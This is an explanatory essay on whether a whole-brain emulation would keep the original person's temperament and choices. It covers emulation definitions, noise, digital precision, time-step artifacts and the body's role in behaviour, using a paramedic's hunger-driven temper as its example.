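# Would a digital copy of a person behave like the original?

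## What it means for a copy to behave like the original

Whole brain emulation, popularly called "uploading", is a proposed technology for turning a particular person's brain into a computer program. A machine would record the structure of the brain in fine detail, software would convert the recording into a working model, and a computer would run the model. Nobody has yet done this with a human brain.

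The original is the living person. The copy, or digital duplicate, is a program meant to reproduce that person, normally built from a brain scan rather than from sources such as the person's letters. The question is whether the copy would keep the original's temperament, loyalties and usual way of making choices once the living body is gone. Whether the copy would be conscious and whether it would be the same person are separate questions, which matter here only when an argument about behaviour depends on them.

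A paramedic may be patient with frightened relatives when she has slept and eaten, but curt with the same sort of people ten hours into a shift with no lunch. To behave like her, a copy would have to be patient or curt in the same circumstances as she is. A copy that was always patient might be more pleasant to work with, but it would not be behaving like her.

### Scanning and running a brain

Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a "roadmap" that grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford, sets out the plan that later researchers have built on. In the simplest version, the scan destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue with chemicals or freeze it, cut it into extremely thin sections and image each section under an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from section to section, finds the synapses (the contacts through which one neuron signals to another),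 estimates how strong each synapse is and what kind of cell it belongs to, and stores the results in a database. A set of update rules specifies how each component changes from one moment to the next, given what its neighbours are doing. The computer runs the model brain by applying these rules to the database repeatedly.

In principle, this plan doesn't require anyone to understand why the brain works. The engineers would not need to find the paramedic's patience in the scan. If the parts and the rules are right, the copy should show her patience along with the rest of her behavior. Sandberg and Bostrom call this a hypothesis and add that some understanding is needed in practice, if only to know which data to collect.

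A scan of dead tissue misses the activity that was going on in the brain before death. Sandberg and Bostrom expect the copy to lose anything the brain held only as a pattern of firing, and so to have no memory of the period just before the scan. They doubt that the damage would go further, because people have recovered as themselves from comas and from near-drownings in cold water during which brain activity stopped. These recoveries are decent evidence about the effects of losing activity but weaker evidence about copying, since those people kept their own brains and bodies, with the chemistry still in place.

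The technology to copy a human brain is a long way off. The largest piece of human brain yet imaged at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). Human checkers had fully corrected the tracing of 104 neurons among its roughly 16,000 cells. Doing the same for all 86 billion neurons is "far beyond technical and economic feasibility" at present, according to the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human*, which summarises a recent review of the field. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay by a writer who once found the idea absurd, describes the first human brain on a computer as "likely in the next few decades".

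Several current projects use "digital twin" for something different. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train one AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging, collected from roughly 100 people over five years. The scanners will record blood flow and magnetic signals but not any one person's neurons and synapses, so a finished model would not be a copy of anybody.

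### Emulation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom took the word "emulation" from computer science. An emulator for an old computer reproduces, step by step, what the machine held in memory and what its processor did with it, so that the old programs run as they used to. It ignores the electrical currents in the original chips because the programs don't depend on their details. A simulation only has to give the right outputs, while an emulation has to get them by reproducing the original's inner causal steps, at some chosen level of detail.

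Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. Such a model can pick up the writer's style and opinions and may be very convincing on the subjects the diary covers. But a diary contains far less information than the brain that wrote it, and many different brains could have produced the same pages. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the model will probably make something up. An emulation would draw on the memory itself, or report that there was none.

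The same gap exists for temper. If the paramedic wrote her diary only on days off, a model trained on it has no evidence of her temper in the tenth hour of a shift. It might still predict her mood then, since many people get irritable when they are hungry, but that prediction would be based on people in general.

An emulation may still be a poor likeness of the original. Zanichelli and colleagues propose minimum standards for calling a model an emulation, including the accuracy of its wiring map, the variety of its cell types and the capacity of its connections to change. A model that meets these standards is only a candidate, and its fidelity, or how closely its output corresponds to the biological brain's, has to be measured separately.

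### Why the same behaviour cannot mean the same acts

Requiring a copy to do exactly what the original does in the same situation would be too strict a test, because the original doesn't always act the same way herself. On two equally ordinary mornings, the paramedic will not use the same words to the same worried husband.

In a footnote, Sandberg and Bostrom give a strict definition that shows where the trouble lies. Let x(t) stand for the complete state of the brain at step t, I for the input reaching it, and O(t) for its output. An update rule f produces the next state, and a second rule g turns the state into output:

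x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

The copy has its own state X and its own rules F and G:

X(t+1) = F(I, X(t)),  O(t) = G(X(t))

The copy starts in nearly the same state as the original, X(0) = x(0) + ε₂, where ε₂ is a small error, and both receive the same inputs. The copy simulates the original if their outputs match to within a tolerance and their states always stay within a set distance of each other, |x(t) − X(t)| < ε₁. It emulates the original if, in addition, its internal rule F is the same as the original's rule f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This extra condition rules out a copy that works differently inside but whose output rule G happens to compensate for the difference.

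A simulation of a chaotic system cannot meet this definition, because a tiny difference at the start keeps growing, as it does in the weather, until the gap between the two runs exceeds ε₁, however small ε₂ is. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, and Sandberg and Bostrom think it very plausible that the brain contains chaotic dynamics too. By their strict definition, then, a brain probably cannot be simulated.

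They respond to this problem by pointing to noise. Brains are full of random disturbance and still produce coherent thoughts, so exact tracking cannot be what matters. A weaker standard would require only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The copy would then be practically indistinguishable from one of the ways the original might have gone on. They say that such a standard "may be possible to define" but do not define it. Their main text nevertheless relies on it, allowing emulations to differ from the original and from each other as long as they stay within the range expected of the original under the same noise.

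In *Identity from the Outside*, a conceptual paper with no experiments, Brunet (2026) argues that it is a category error to compare what a copy does after six months with what the original did, because the original would not have done the same thing twice either. Brunet says the right comparison is between the spread of responses the copy might give and the spread the original might give. Brunet compares this to climate, which forecasters can describe much further ahead than they can predict the weather.

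The spread of responses has to be tied to situations, as in P(response | history, context), the probability of each response given what has happened before and what is going on now. Two paramedics might be curt equally often over a year but be quite different to work with, because one is curt when hungry and the other when contradicted. A disposition, in this sense, is a standing tendency to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation, while conduct is what someone actually does, which also depends on circumstances. If the first paramedic is well fed on holiday and curt with nobody, she still has the same dispositions she had at work.

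A person's responses vary even when the same situation recurs. This variation is the noise floor, and no copy can be expected to do better. Brunet takes an example from Park and colleagues, who built AI agents from two-hour interviews with 1,052 people and had the agents answer survey questions. The agents matched people's answers 85% as often as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. If someone repeats 80 answers out of 100, an agent that gets 68 of them right scores 85%.

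Nobody observes the whole range of what a person might do. As Brunet concedes, we estimate it from a few repetitions and a model, so any verdict on a copy depends partly on the model's assumptions. The paramedic cannot be asked again after she dies, so anyone who wants to know her noise floor has to measure it while she is alive.

### How much likeness counts as success

Sandberg and Bostrom rank possible achievements in emulation by level, and three of the levels concern behaviour. At level 4, a "species generic" emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and can learn as humans do, but it need not resemble any particular person.

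Level 5 is an individual emulation. Its activity resembles the original brain's more than any other brain's, and it keeps most of the original's memories and skills. Someone who knew an animal should be able to recognise its emulation.

At level 6a, the copy can fill a social role, such as doing all the tasks of a job normally done by a human. The strictest version of this is a personalised Turing test, which the copy passes if people who know the original cannot tell its responses from hers. An ordinary Turing test checks only whether a judge can tell a machine from some human being, and Brunet points out that an invented character can pass it. The choice of judge also matters a good deal, because a spouse will notice things that a stranger cannot.

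Neither level 5 nor level 6a fully settles the question about the paramedic. Level 5 requires only that the copy be more like her than like anyone else, and a copy that had completely lost her short temper could still meet that standard. Level 6a depends on what the judges try, and twenty minutes of friendly conversation with a rested copy would not bring the temper out. Sandberg and Bostrom set level 6a aside as poorly understood and hard to measure.

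Researchers can already make a crude version of the level 5 comparison. In *Competitive interactions shape mammalian brain network dynamics and computation*, Luppi, Sanz Perl and colleagues (2026) modelled the brains of 100 people. They started each model from that person's own map of large nerve tracts and tuned it to reproduce which brain regions rise and fall in activity together. The correlation between simulated and recorded patterns averaged 0.51 when regions in the model could only reinforce one another, and 0.74 when they could also suppress one another. Allowing suppression also made the models more specific to their own subjects, so a model can capture some of what is particular to a person's brain activity. But these models treat each region as a single unit, the score measures the same kind of pattern the researchers tuned them to reproduce, and they produce brain signals but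 no behaviour.

### Why the answer is not simply yes

One quick answer is that a copy must behave like the original to count as faithful. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, surveyed 22 people who work on preserving human bodies and brains for possible future revival. One respondent wrote that a faithful emulation of someone who had been enthusiastic about emulation would remain enthusiastic, "by definition of faithful emulation".

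If "faithful" means "behaves the same", then the claim that a faithful copy would behave like the original is true by definition. No result could count against it, and we can't use it to predict how any copy that somebody might build would behave. Sandberg and Bostrom run a similar risk when they define an emulation as a model with all the "relevant properties" of the brain, though they say that deciding which properties are relevant is a crucial issue.

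Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding what to copy before they look at behaviour. Suppose a team copies only the connectome (the map of which neurons connect to which) and the strength of every synapse. The team can then test the claim that the paramedic's copy stays within her range of behaviour, which could turn out to be false. They could then add neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond, and repeat the test.

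Opinions vary on how much biological detail a copy would need. Most people at the 2007 workshop thought the necessary level lay somewhere between individual firing neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside them, while two suspected that early attempts would have to go down to the state of protein complexes. The plan assumes that details below some level don't matter. Sandberg and Bostrom informally judged it very likely that a copy would need neuromodulators that science had not yet discovered, somewhat likely that it would need the body's chemical environment, and very unlikely that it would need quantum effects. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still list the necessary details as an unresolved question that only experiments can answer.

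### Substrate, body and circumstances

The respondent in the survey by McKenzie and colleagues also said that someone with philosophical doubts about emulation would probably be unhappy to learn that they were now running on a computer. A good copy of that person would therefore behave in a way the original never had, because it would have the same doubts in a new situation.

Copying a person changes the mind's substrate (the physical material it runs on), its body and its circumstances. The system that Sandberg and Bostrom sketch has a separate part for each. A brain emulator replaces living cells with electronic circuits. A body simulator or a robot replaces the body, which supplied the brain with hormones, nutrients and dissolved gases as well as sights and sounds. An environment simulator may replace the surroundings. The copy's circumstances also include what it knows about its own position,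 for instance that someone could pause or reset it.

Suppose the paramedic's copy answers emergency calls for a month and is never curt. Perhaps the circuits, or the scan behind them, left out a mechanism that her temper depended on. Perhaps the mechanism is there but receives no signals of hunger or fatigue, because the simulated body is never hungry or tired. Or perhaps the work is easier, with a break every two hours. The copy would behave the same way in each case. Researchers would have to change one thing at a time to tell these explanations apart, for example by first giving the copy the paramedic's old shifts and then adding signals of hunger and lack of sleep. If the copy turns curt, the disposition survived. If it doesn't, either the copying lost the disposition or the signals were wrong, and more work is needed to find out which.

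### Four views

One view is that a copy with the right causal organisation would behave like the original, temper included, on any hardware. This fits functionalism, which holds that mental states are defined by what they do, not what they are made of. A second view is that copying the brain is not enough, and that the copy would also need a body, real or simulated, to be curt when the paramedic would have been. A third is that living matter does something that a program would not reproduce, however detailed the scan. A fourth is that the copy would start out just like the paramedic and then change, because its life would differ from hers.

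Some of these views are compatible. For example, someone could hold the hardware view about the copy's first morning and still expect it to have a different character by its tenth year.

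## The view that a faithful brain copy would behave the same on any hardware

A chess program makes the same moves on a phone as on a supercomputer, as long as both have time to finish the calculation, because the moves depend on the program's steps and not on the chips that carry them out. People who think the hardware doesn't matter expect the same of a copied brain. If a program goes through the steps that the paramedic's brain would have gone through, it should be curt whenever she would have been, on any hardware.

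Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Activity in the nervous system causes a person's behaviour.
2. A computer can calculate that activity.
3. Below some level of detail, the brain's finer workings stop making a difference to behaviour.
4. So a program that is correct down to that level will behave like the original on any machine that can run it.

This view applies functionalism to behaviour. *Misbehaving Machines* (Shores, 2011), a critique of brain emulation, quotes the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who wrote that an electronic computer could have the same functional organisation as one made of cogs and wheels, or as a group of clerks with paper and pencil. But a claim about behaviour requires weaker assumptions than functionalism does. Sandberg and Bostrom think a copy could fill a person's social role even if no strong metaphysical assumption were true. For example, someone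 who believes that a program could never feel hungry can still accept that it would snap at people when its hunger signals were high.

### Computing what a brain does

It is hard to dispute that nervous activity causes behaviour. When a tired, hungry paramedic snaps at a relative, nerves drive the muscles of her mouth and throat, and those nerves fire because of what happened in her brain a moment before. Hunger and fatigue affect her behaviour as inputs to the brain. Whether a copy would need a body to supply those inputs is a separate dispute.

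The spinal cord also learns, so a scan of only the brain would lose some of a person's learned control of their body. A standard simulated cord might adapt to the copied brain, but Sandberg and Bostrom warn that this could take months, during which the simulated body would be more or less paralysed. Scanning the cord as well would add little work, since it has about one ten-thousandth as many neurons as the brain.

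The claim that a computer can calculate all this rests on the physical Church–Turing thesis, the idea that a Turing machine can compute anything that a physical process can compute. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that follows simple rules one step at a time. If brain activity is a computation in this sense, some program would reproduce it.

Nobody has proved the thesis, and Sandberg and Bostrom describe how it could turn out to be false of brains. Researchers might find a mental ability that no Turing machine could have, or well-built emulations might keep failing for no other apparent reason. The argument could still hold if some brain activity were uncomputable, as long as that activity had no effect on behaviour.

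The thesis does not imply that the calculation would be practical, and hardware clearly matters for speed. If a computer needs an hour to work out one second of brain activity, the copy could not answer a real emergency call, and it could behave like the paramedic only in a simulated world that runs equally slowly.

### Leaving out the finest details

No computer could track every atom in a brain, so the program has to leave out some detail. It can do so safely if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. When two kinds of process differ enormously in size, speed or energy, the larger or slower one may not depend on the details of the smaller or faster one.

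In a laser, for example, atoms interact with an oscillating electromagnetic field in complicated ways, but a model that includes no atoms can predict how the patterns of light in the beam grow and decay. Similarly, an emulator for an old computer can ignore the currents in the original chips. But in a turbulent fluid there is no gap between the large and small scales, so nobody can predict the large-scale flow without simulating the small scale as well.

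Neuroscientists have had some success in simplifying models of single neurons. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which represents the channels that let charged atoms through a neuron's membrane, needs about 1,200 arithmetic operations for each millisecond of simulated time. A later model by Eugene Izhikevich has only two variables and needs 13 operations. Izhikevich's model can show 21 features of real firing and the Hodgkin–Huxley model 19, according to a comparison that Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce. This is encouraging, but the comparison leaves out the cell's branches and synapses, and matching one cell's firing patterns falls far short of matching a person's behaviour.

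### Digital people and the replacement argument

Holden Karnofsky's *Digital People FAQ*, published on Cold Takes, describes a digital person as a detailed simulation of a specific person in a virtual environment. The simulation would react to virtual hunger, virtual weather and a virtual inbox just as the original would react to the real ones. Karnofsky compares it to the American football player Jerry Rice in a 1990s video game, and asks readers to imagine the game improving until the simulated Rice gives interviews and files his taxes exactly as the real one would.

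Karnofsky also thinks that a quite simple virtual body might be good enough, as long as the copy could talk, read and type. But a copy with such a body might never receive virtual hunger signals, so nobody would find out whether it reacted to them as the original did.

Karnofsky supports his picture with a thought experiment similar to one in the philosopher David Chalmers's *The Conscious Mind* (1996). Suppose a surgeon replaces one neuron in a patient's brain with an electronic device that responds to signals from neighbouring neurons exactly as the original did. The rest of the brain carries on as before, so the patient's behaviour doesn't change. The surgeon then replaces the other neurons one by one until none are left. If the patient's experience faded along the way, the patient might notice and say so, but that would be a change in behaviour, which the devices' identical outputs rule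 out. Karnofsky concludes that the experience would not fade.

Karnofsky's argument therefore starts from a claim about behaviour and draws a conclusion about experience. By giving each device the same outputs as the neuron it replaces, he assumes that the patient would behave the same, so the thought experiment can't count as evidence that a copy would behave like the original.

If every replacement part does exactly what the old part did, the whole brain will also behave as it did before. The remaining question is whether engineers could build such parts. A neuron passes on electrical pulses, but it also responds to hormones and other chemicals, and over months it grows and withdraws branches. A device that matched the neuron's pulses for an afternoon but did none of these other things would gradually stop matching it.

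The roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a version in which the surgeon checks whether the patient has changed. In his story, which Shores retells, the patient stays awake while a computer learns to model one thin layer of neurons and then temporarily takes over from it. The surgeon removes the layer only if the patient reports no change, and then moves on to the next. But during the operation, the patient could hardly report a change of temper that would show only ten hours into a shift.

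### Analog brains and digital computers

A common objection is that brains are analog and computers are digital. The voltage across a neuron's membrane can take any value within its range, and so can the time between two spikes, the brief electrical pulses neurons send. A digital computer has to round each to one of a fixed number of values.

With M bits, a program can distinguish 2^M values. Sandberg and Bostrom give the ratio of the signal to the rounding error as approximately

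20 log₁₀(2^M) decibels,

or about 6 decibels per bit. For 16 bits, 2^16 is 65,536, the logarithm is about 4.82 and the ratio is about 96 decibels. The signal then has roughly four billion times the power of the rounding error.

Brains are much noisier than that. In recordings of the combined electrical activity of many neurons, Sandberg and Bostrom put the fluctuations due to firing in the region of millivolts and the background noise at tens of microvolts. If the ratio is about 100 to 1, or 40 decibels, seven bits of precision would match it.

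Single neurons appear to be noisier still. In *Measuring the signal-to-noise ratio of a neuron*, Czanner and colleagues (2015) found ratios from −3 to −29 decibels, or about 2 to 800 times as much noise as signal. They had to define the ratio by errors in predicting a neuron's spikes, so the comparison with 96 decibels is rough, but it gives no reason to think that 16 bits would be too few.

In practice, precision depends mostly on computing resources. Linssen and Koene (2025) write in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that the 64-bit numbers computers now use by default have 52 bits for the digits, while some brain models use 8 bits or fewer to save memory. Analog chips would avoid rounding, but they have their own electrical noise and their components vary.

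Some theorists go further and argue that a machine with truly continuous quantities could compute things that no Turing machine can. It would need extremely precise values, and Sandberg and Bostrom think noise and the graininess of matter probably rule out such precision.

Shores replies that analog noise is useful. In a 1991 experiment, A. F. Murray trained an artificial neural network to recognise vowels. Limiting the number of bits made the network learn worse, while adding analog noise of around 20% to its connection strengths and activity made it learn better. When a program rounds the connection strengths, it loses any adjustment smaller than the last digit. Noise blurs the strengths but still lets small adjustments add up. Shores concludes that a brain emulation needs analog variation.

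Gwern (2011), in an online reply also titled *Misbehaving Machines*, argues that using more bits would solve the problem. Murray's network apparently used 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, and ordinary computers already used 64 bits by 2011. This argument seems right, because a program can store each connection strength to about 15 digits and then add random noise, which gives it both the small adjustments and the blurring.

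Shores also worries that a digital copy of someone who prefers analog recordings might lose that preference. But if the listener can really hear a difference, it changes how their neurons fire, and a model whose errors are smaller than the brain's own noise can represent that change.

### Noise and divergence

Brains are partly random, while computers follow fixed rules. A synapse may contain so few molecules of a given kind that chance determines whether a chain of chemical reactions starts. Sandberg and Bostrom propose adding random numbers to the model, either from a formula whose output takes an extremely long time to repeat or from a physical device that uses quantum effects. This would fail only if the apparent noise in the brain carried information.

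The noise would have to be the right strength and kind. A signal slightly too weak to trigger a neuron can trigger it when noise pushes in the same direction, so noise sometimes helps a nervous system detect faint signals. With too little noise, the paramedic's copy might be more predictable than she was, and with too much it might be erratic.

Shores doubts that a computer could easily imitate the brain's noise. Neural fluctuations often resemble 1/f noise, in which slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot called such randomness "wild" because extreme events are far more common than under a bell curve and each event affects later ones. Gwern replies that statisticians simulate many distributions besides the bell curve, and that the one behind this noise is just another of them.

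Shores also confuses the 1/f pattern of noise with the distribution of its values. A 1/f pattern concerns the relative strength of slow and fast fluctuations, and noise with this pattern can still have values that follow a bell curve. A neuron also can't produce swings of unlimited size, because its firing rate is limited.

Shores argues that even with the right noise, a copy would diverge from its original, and uses a slot machine as an example. A replica that matched the original on every spin would let someone predict the original, which is supposed to be unpredictable. A replica with its own unpredictable results might be more faithful, but its history would soon differ from the original's. If brains work like this, the original and the copy "could even veer off wildly".

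Gwern points out that a copy could diverge from the original even if neither brain had any noise. Suppose a man decides, before his scan, to recall a memory of a single digit and become a Muslim if it is a 1 or an atheist if it is a 0. The scan is perfect except for an error in that digit, so the man and his copy adopt opposite beliefs. A commenter on Gwern's post adds that noise alone would make a copy no more different from its original than people are from their own recent selves.

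The commenter is right only if the copy's noise is the same kind as the original's. If so, the slot machine is a good example for the hardware view. A casino that orders a replica wants the same odds of paying out and doesn't care about the sequence of results. Likewise, the paramedic's copy only has to be as likely as she is to give each response. Shores is probably right that their lives would diverge, but this does not show that the copy began with a different character.

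### Time steps and false synchrony

Neurons change continuously, but a digital simulation usually advances in time steps. Modellers choose the step length, often by rule of thumb, and halving it typically doubles the computation. If the step is one millisecond, a neuron that should fire at 3.2 milliseconds and another that should fire at 3.7 will both fire at 4. Their signals may then reach a third cell together instead of half a millisecond apart, and that cell may respond to a coincidence that would not have happened in the brain.

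*On Numerical Simulations of Integrate-and-Fire Neural Networks* (Hansel and colleagues, 1998) showed that standard methods need very small time steps to reproduce the synchrony of large networks accurately, and proposed a simple improvement. *Reproducing Polychronization* (Pauli, Weidel and colleagues, 2018) showed how large the errors can be in a well-known model, Izhikevich's network of 1,000 of his computationally efficient model neurons. That network produced thousands of "polychronous groups", sets of neurons that can fire in a repeating pattern with precise delays, and a rhythm of about 40 cycles per second. Pauli and colleagues compared the original with two versions that calculated each neuron's state in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. One still forced the spikes onto a 1-millisecond grid, and the other used a 0.1-millisecond grid for the spikes and the delays between neurons.

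| | Original | Finer calculation, 1 ms grid | Finer calculation, 0.1 ms grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average firing rate (spikes per second) | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.84 |
| Main rhythm (cycles per second) | about 40 | about 27 | about 25 |
| Groups found | 4,300 | 13,000 | 151 |

The finer grid cut the number of groups from 13,000 to 151 but barely changed the firing rate, so checking the firing rate alone would not have revealed the difference. The coarse calculation had created the 40-cycle rhythm. Because the network strengthens or weakens its connections according to the timing of spikes, false synchrony can also change what it learns.

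Linssen and Koene note that the false synchrony gradually disappears as the time step gets smaller, so modellers can shorten the step until the results stop changing. With some simple neuron models, a program can instead skip directly to the exact time of the next spike. Adding noise removes the effect in one class of otherwise noise-free models, according to *Statistics of spike trains in conductance-based neural networks*.

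The error comes from the program, so whatever the hardware, Izhikevich's original code would produce the false rhythm and better code would avoid it. But a short enough time step only ensures that the program solves its equations accurately, and the equations may still leave out something that matters.

### Whether the brain has a cut-off

Scale separation is the premise that remains an open empirical question. Sandberg and Bostrom call it a key assumption and accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if the brain had no suitable cut-off.

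In an experiment by Houweling and Brecht, stimulating a single neuron could influence a decision about a sensation. Very small disturbances can therefore change behaviour. A model that includes every neuron could capture such effects, but it would have difficulty reproducing behaviour if the movements of individual molecules mattered in the same way.

One possible cut-off is at the synapse, where a simple rule for how signals and connection strengths change might replace the detailed chemistry. Another is between single molecules and their concentrations. Concentrations can be inadequate because some parts of a synapse are extremely small, and a chemical switch that would be stable in a larger volume can become unstable with only a few molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that a model might need only the statistics of such events, without following each molecule.

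Genetic studies show that molecular differences between people affect behaviour. Linssen and Koene give the example of COMT, a gene for an enzyme that breaks down dopamine. Researchers have linked a common variant of the gene to better working memory. Large studies have also found hundreds of places in the genome that are associated with intelligence scores, each with a tiny effect. Scale separation could still hold, because a model might represent a variant like the one in COMT with a single number for how quickly dopamine disappears. But someone would have to know that the number matters and work it out for the person being copied, and there could be hundreds of such numbers.

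There may be no sharp cut-off for how much detail a copy needs. Detailed models divide a neuron into up to thousands of compartments, and when modellers merge compartments to save computation, the errors grow gradually. Linssen and Koene say there is no well-established rule for how many compartments are enough. They see no fundamental reason why a sufficiently detailed simulation could not behave indistinguishably from the original, but they say it is unclear how much detail that would take.

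Mitelut (2024), in *A theory of neural emulators*, proposes emulating a brain without specifying its mechanisms. Researchers would record an animal's brain activity and behaviour together and train a machine-learning model to predict both. Mitelut conjectures that, with enough sufficiently detailed data, the model would become indistinguishable from the animal. Mitelut estimates that recording 15 rodents at 128 sites each for two years would yield about as much data as OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

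Mitelut's main evidence is that surgeons can produce speech, emotions or a desire to act by stimulating the brains of awake patients, so the brain can apparently reach these states by more than one route. But a stimulated patient still has a whole living brain to produce what happens next, and the model would not. Like a model trained on a diary, it would also have to guess about any situation that nobody had recorded.

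## The view that the copy would also need its body, real or simulated

When the paramedic misses lunch, her blood sugar starts to fall. Her brain responds by making her adrenal glands release cortisol and adrenaline, which help raise her blood sugar. The cortisol also acts on receptors in her brain, which affects what the brain does next. Cosmelli and Thompson (2010), in *Embodiment or Envatment?*, describe this as one of many loops that run through both brain and body. A program that reproduced only her brain would lack the body's part of each loop, and people who hold the embodiment view expect it to act differently from her or not to work at all.

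The equations that define emulation treat the input I as something that arrives from outside, but much of a living person's input depends on what her brain did a moment earlier. To include this, let b(t) stand for the state of her body and e(t) for her surroundings:

b(t+1) = h(b(t), O(t), e(t)),  I(t) = s(b(t), e(t))

The rule h describes how her body responds to her brain's output, and s describes the signals her body sends back. A copy with a perfect model of her brain could still diverge from her if h or s were wrong, because it would soon receive different inputs from hers. Mineault and colleagues' *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) restates Sandberg and Bostrom's definition so that a successful model must predict the state of the body as well as the brain.

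According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article on *Evolving Enactivism*, supporters of embodied cognitive science hold that the body both influences thinking and is part of the system that does the thinking. Only the claim about influence matters for predicting behaviour. If hunger changes what the paramedic says, a copy without hunger will talk differently, whether or not her body counts as part of her mind.

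### The brain in a vat

In one thought experiment, surgeons remove a brain, keep it alive in a vat of nutrients and wire its nerves to a computer that sends it the signals it used to get from its body. Philosophers usually assume the brain would carry on as before. In *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?* (2011), Thompson and Cosmelli ask what engineers would have to build to make that true.

A brain kept alive outside a body would first need a blood supply, and a steady flow would not be enough. Active parts of the brain draw more blood, and because much of the brain's activity arises spontaneously, nobody could predict how much each part would need. The pumps would have to respond to the brain from moment to moment, and the brain would have to help regulate them, as it does the heart and lungs.

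The engineers would also have to imitate the senses. Their equipment would have to stimulate every fibre of the optic nerve in the right pattern and change the pattern whenever the brain tried to move its eyes. Thompson and Cosmelli cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that no computer could calculate all this fast enough, and that there are too many possible scenes to store. They conclude that the engineers would do better to give the brain artificial eyes and limbs that it could control.

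By this stage the vat regulates itself, senses its surroundings and moves about in them. Thompson and Cosmelli propose assuming, until someone refutes it, that "any adequately functional 'vat' will be a surrogate body". They add that this body could be made of different materials from ours as long as its functional organisation was similar enough.

Thompson and Cosmelli's argument is about consciousness, and only part of it applies to the behaviour of a digital copy. Simulated neurons don't need oxygen, so a copy doesn't need blood to keep it alive. But blood also carries information. If the paramedic's low blood sugar affects her temper, the copy needs some equivalent to behave like her.

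Their case for real eyes and limbs over virtual ones is also weaker for a copy. A simulated brain, unlike a living one, can be paused while a computer works out what it should see next. The signals only need to be accurate enough to keep the copy's behaviour within the original's range.

The neurologist Antonio Damasio thinks that bodily feelings help to guide decisions. He suspected that a brain in a vat might have "some mind" if it received realistic signals from an imitation body, but doubted that the signals could match those of a real body. The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro objected that if the signals did match, the brain should work normally, and if they couldn't match, the thought experiment made no sense. Thompson and Cosmelli defend Damasio by pointing out that two brains with the same inputs can diverge, as chaotic systems do. Most bodily signals are responses to what the brain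 has just done, so the two brains would soon need different signals.

This is a good argument against playing the copy a recording of the paramedic's bodily signals. If she stayed calm during the recording but the copy becomes frightened, the copy will receive signals of a slow heartbeat when its heart should be racing. The copy needs a body that reacts as hers would have. This requirement applies to the rule h, and the two lives don't have to match moment by moment.

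### What uploading would change

Linssen and Lemmens (2016), in *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety*, distinguish the body's role in keeping the brain alive from its role in connecting the brain to the world. A computer would take over the first role by keeping the mind running, but the copy would still need some kind of body to perceive and act. They conclude that uploading could change a person's embodiment but never abolish it.

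Their reason is that reasoning and control of the body did not evolve as separate systems in the human brain. Many brain regions, including frontal areas involved in planning, contain maps in which neighbouring cells correspond to neighbouring points on the skin or in the field of view. The cerebellum, long known for its role in skilled movement, also contributes to language and emotion. Linssen and Lemmens add that abstract ideas may grow out of physical experience. For instance, we may say that share prices are "going up" because we have watched the level rise as someone filled a cup.

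This shows that a scan couldn't safely leave out the brain regions that handle the body. It's weaker evidence that those regions need a working body afterwards, because a copy of an adult would already have learned what "up" means. The effects of isolation are more relevant to that claim. Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulation could run for a short time without a body, but they expect having a body to matter in the long run because people deprived of sensation or movement develop mental and perceptual problems within days.

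Michael Bess makes the most demanding version of the claim in an online essay, *Appendix K*. He thinks an uploaded mind would not be recognisably human unless its machine body reproduced most of the abilities and limitations of a human one, including hormones, pain, disease, hunger and lapses of attention. It would also need a human social life, with friends, enemies and work. Much of this list concerns being human in general, so a copy could have everything on it and still behave differently from the original, for example by not being curt when the paramedic would have been.

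### What a simulated body would have to supply

In Sandberg and Bostrom's design, the body simulator turns the emulated brain's outgoing signals into movement and returns whatever the senses would have reported.

Movement is the part that engineers understand best. By 2008 they had a mechanical model of a walking person with 54 muscles, and a model with 200 bones that ran on an ordinary workstation. Sandberg and Bostrom scaled up a detailed simulation of 30 arm muscles to the body's 600 or so, and estimated that the whole body would need about a hundred trillion operations per second. El Capitan, a recent supercomputer that Zanichelli and colleagues use for comparison, can do about 17,000 times as many.

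Controlling such a body is harder than simulating it. The walking model had no nervous system, and its makers used it to find the gait that wasted the least energy. A person's muscles and nerves constantly exchange signals, even when the person is standing still, so Sandberg and Bostrom warn that a new copy may need time to learn to use its body. They also suggest recording the signals in a living person's nerves, which engineers could use to test the simulated body.

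The internal organs also send signals to the brain, partly through the spinal cord and partly through the vagus nerve, which bypasses it. The paramedic's heart speeds up when an angry relative shouts at her, and her brain receives signals about the change. Simple models can already calculate how much oxygen is in the blood, and Sandberg and Bostrom think this might be enough to link physical effort to the state of the brain. But a copy of someone who gets irritable when her heart is pounding would need a heart rate that responds to fear and anger as well as to physical effort.

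The blood also brings the brain nutrients, hormones, salts, dissolved gases and possibly signals from the immune system. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that the body's chemistry involves about 2,000 to 2,500 small molecules. A simulation would need to include only those that can pass from the blood into the brain, and the levels of most of these change over seconds or more slowly.

That means simulating the chemistry takes little computation. Suppose a program updated 2,500 levels once a second and used a thousand operations for each. It would need 2.5 million operations per second, about as many as simulating 200 of Izhikevich's simple neurons. It would need more if the levels differed from one part of the brain to another, or if the model also had to include protein interactions, of which there may be about 650,000.

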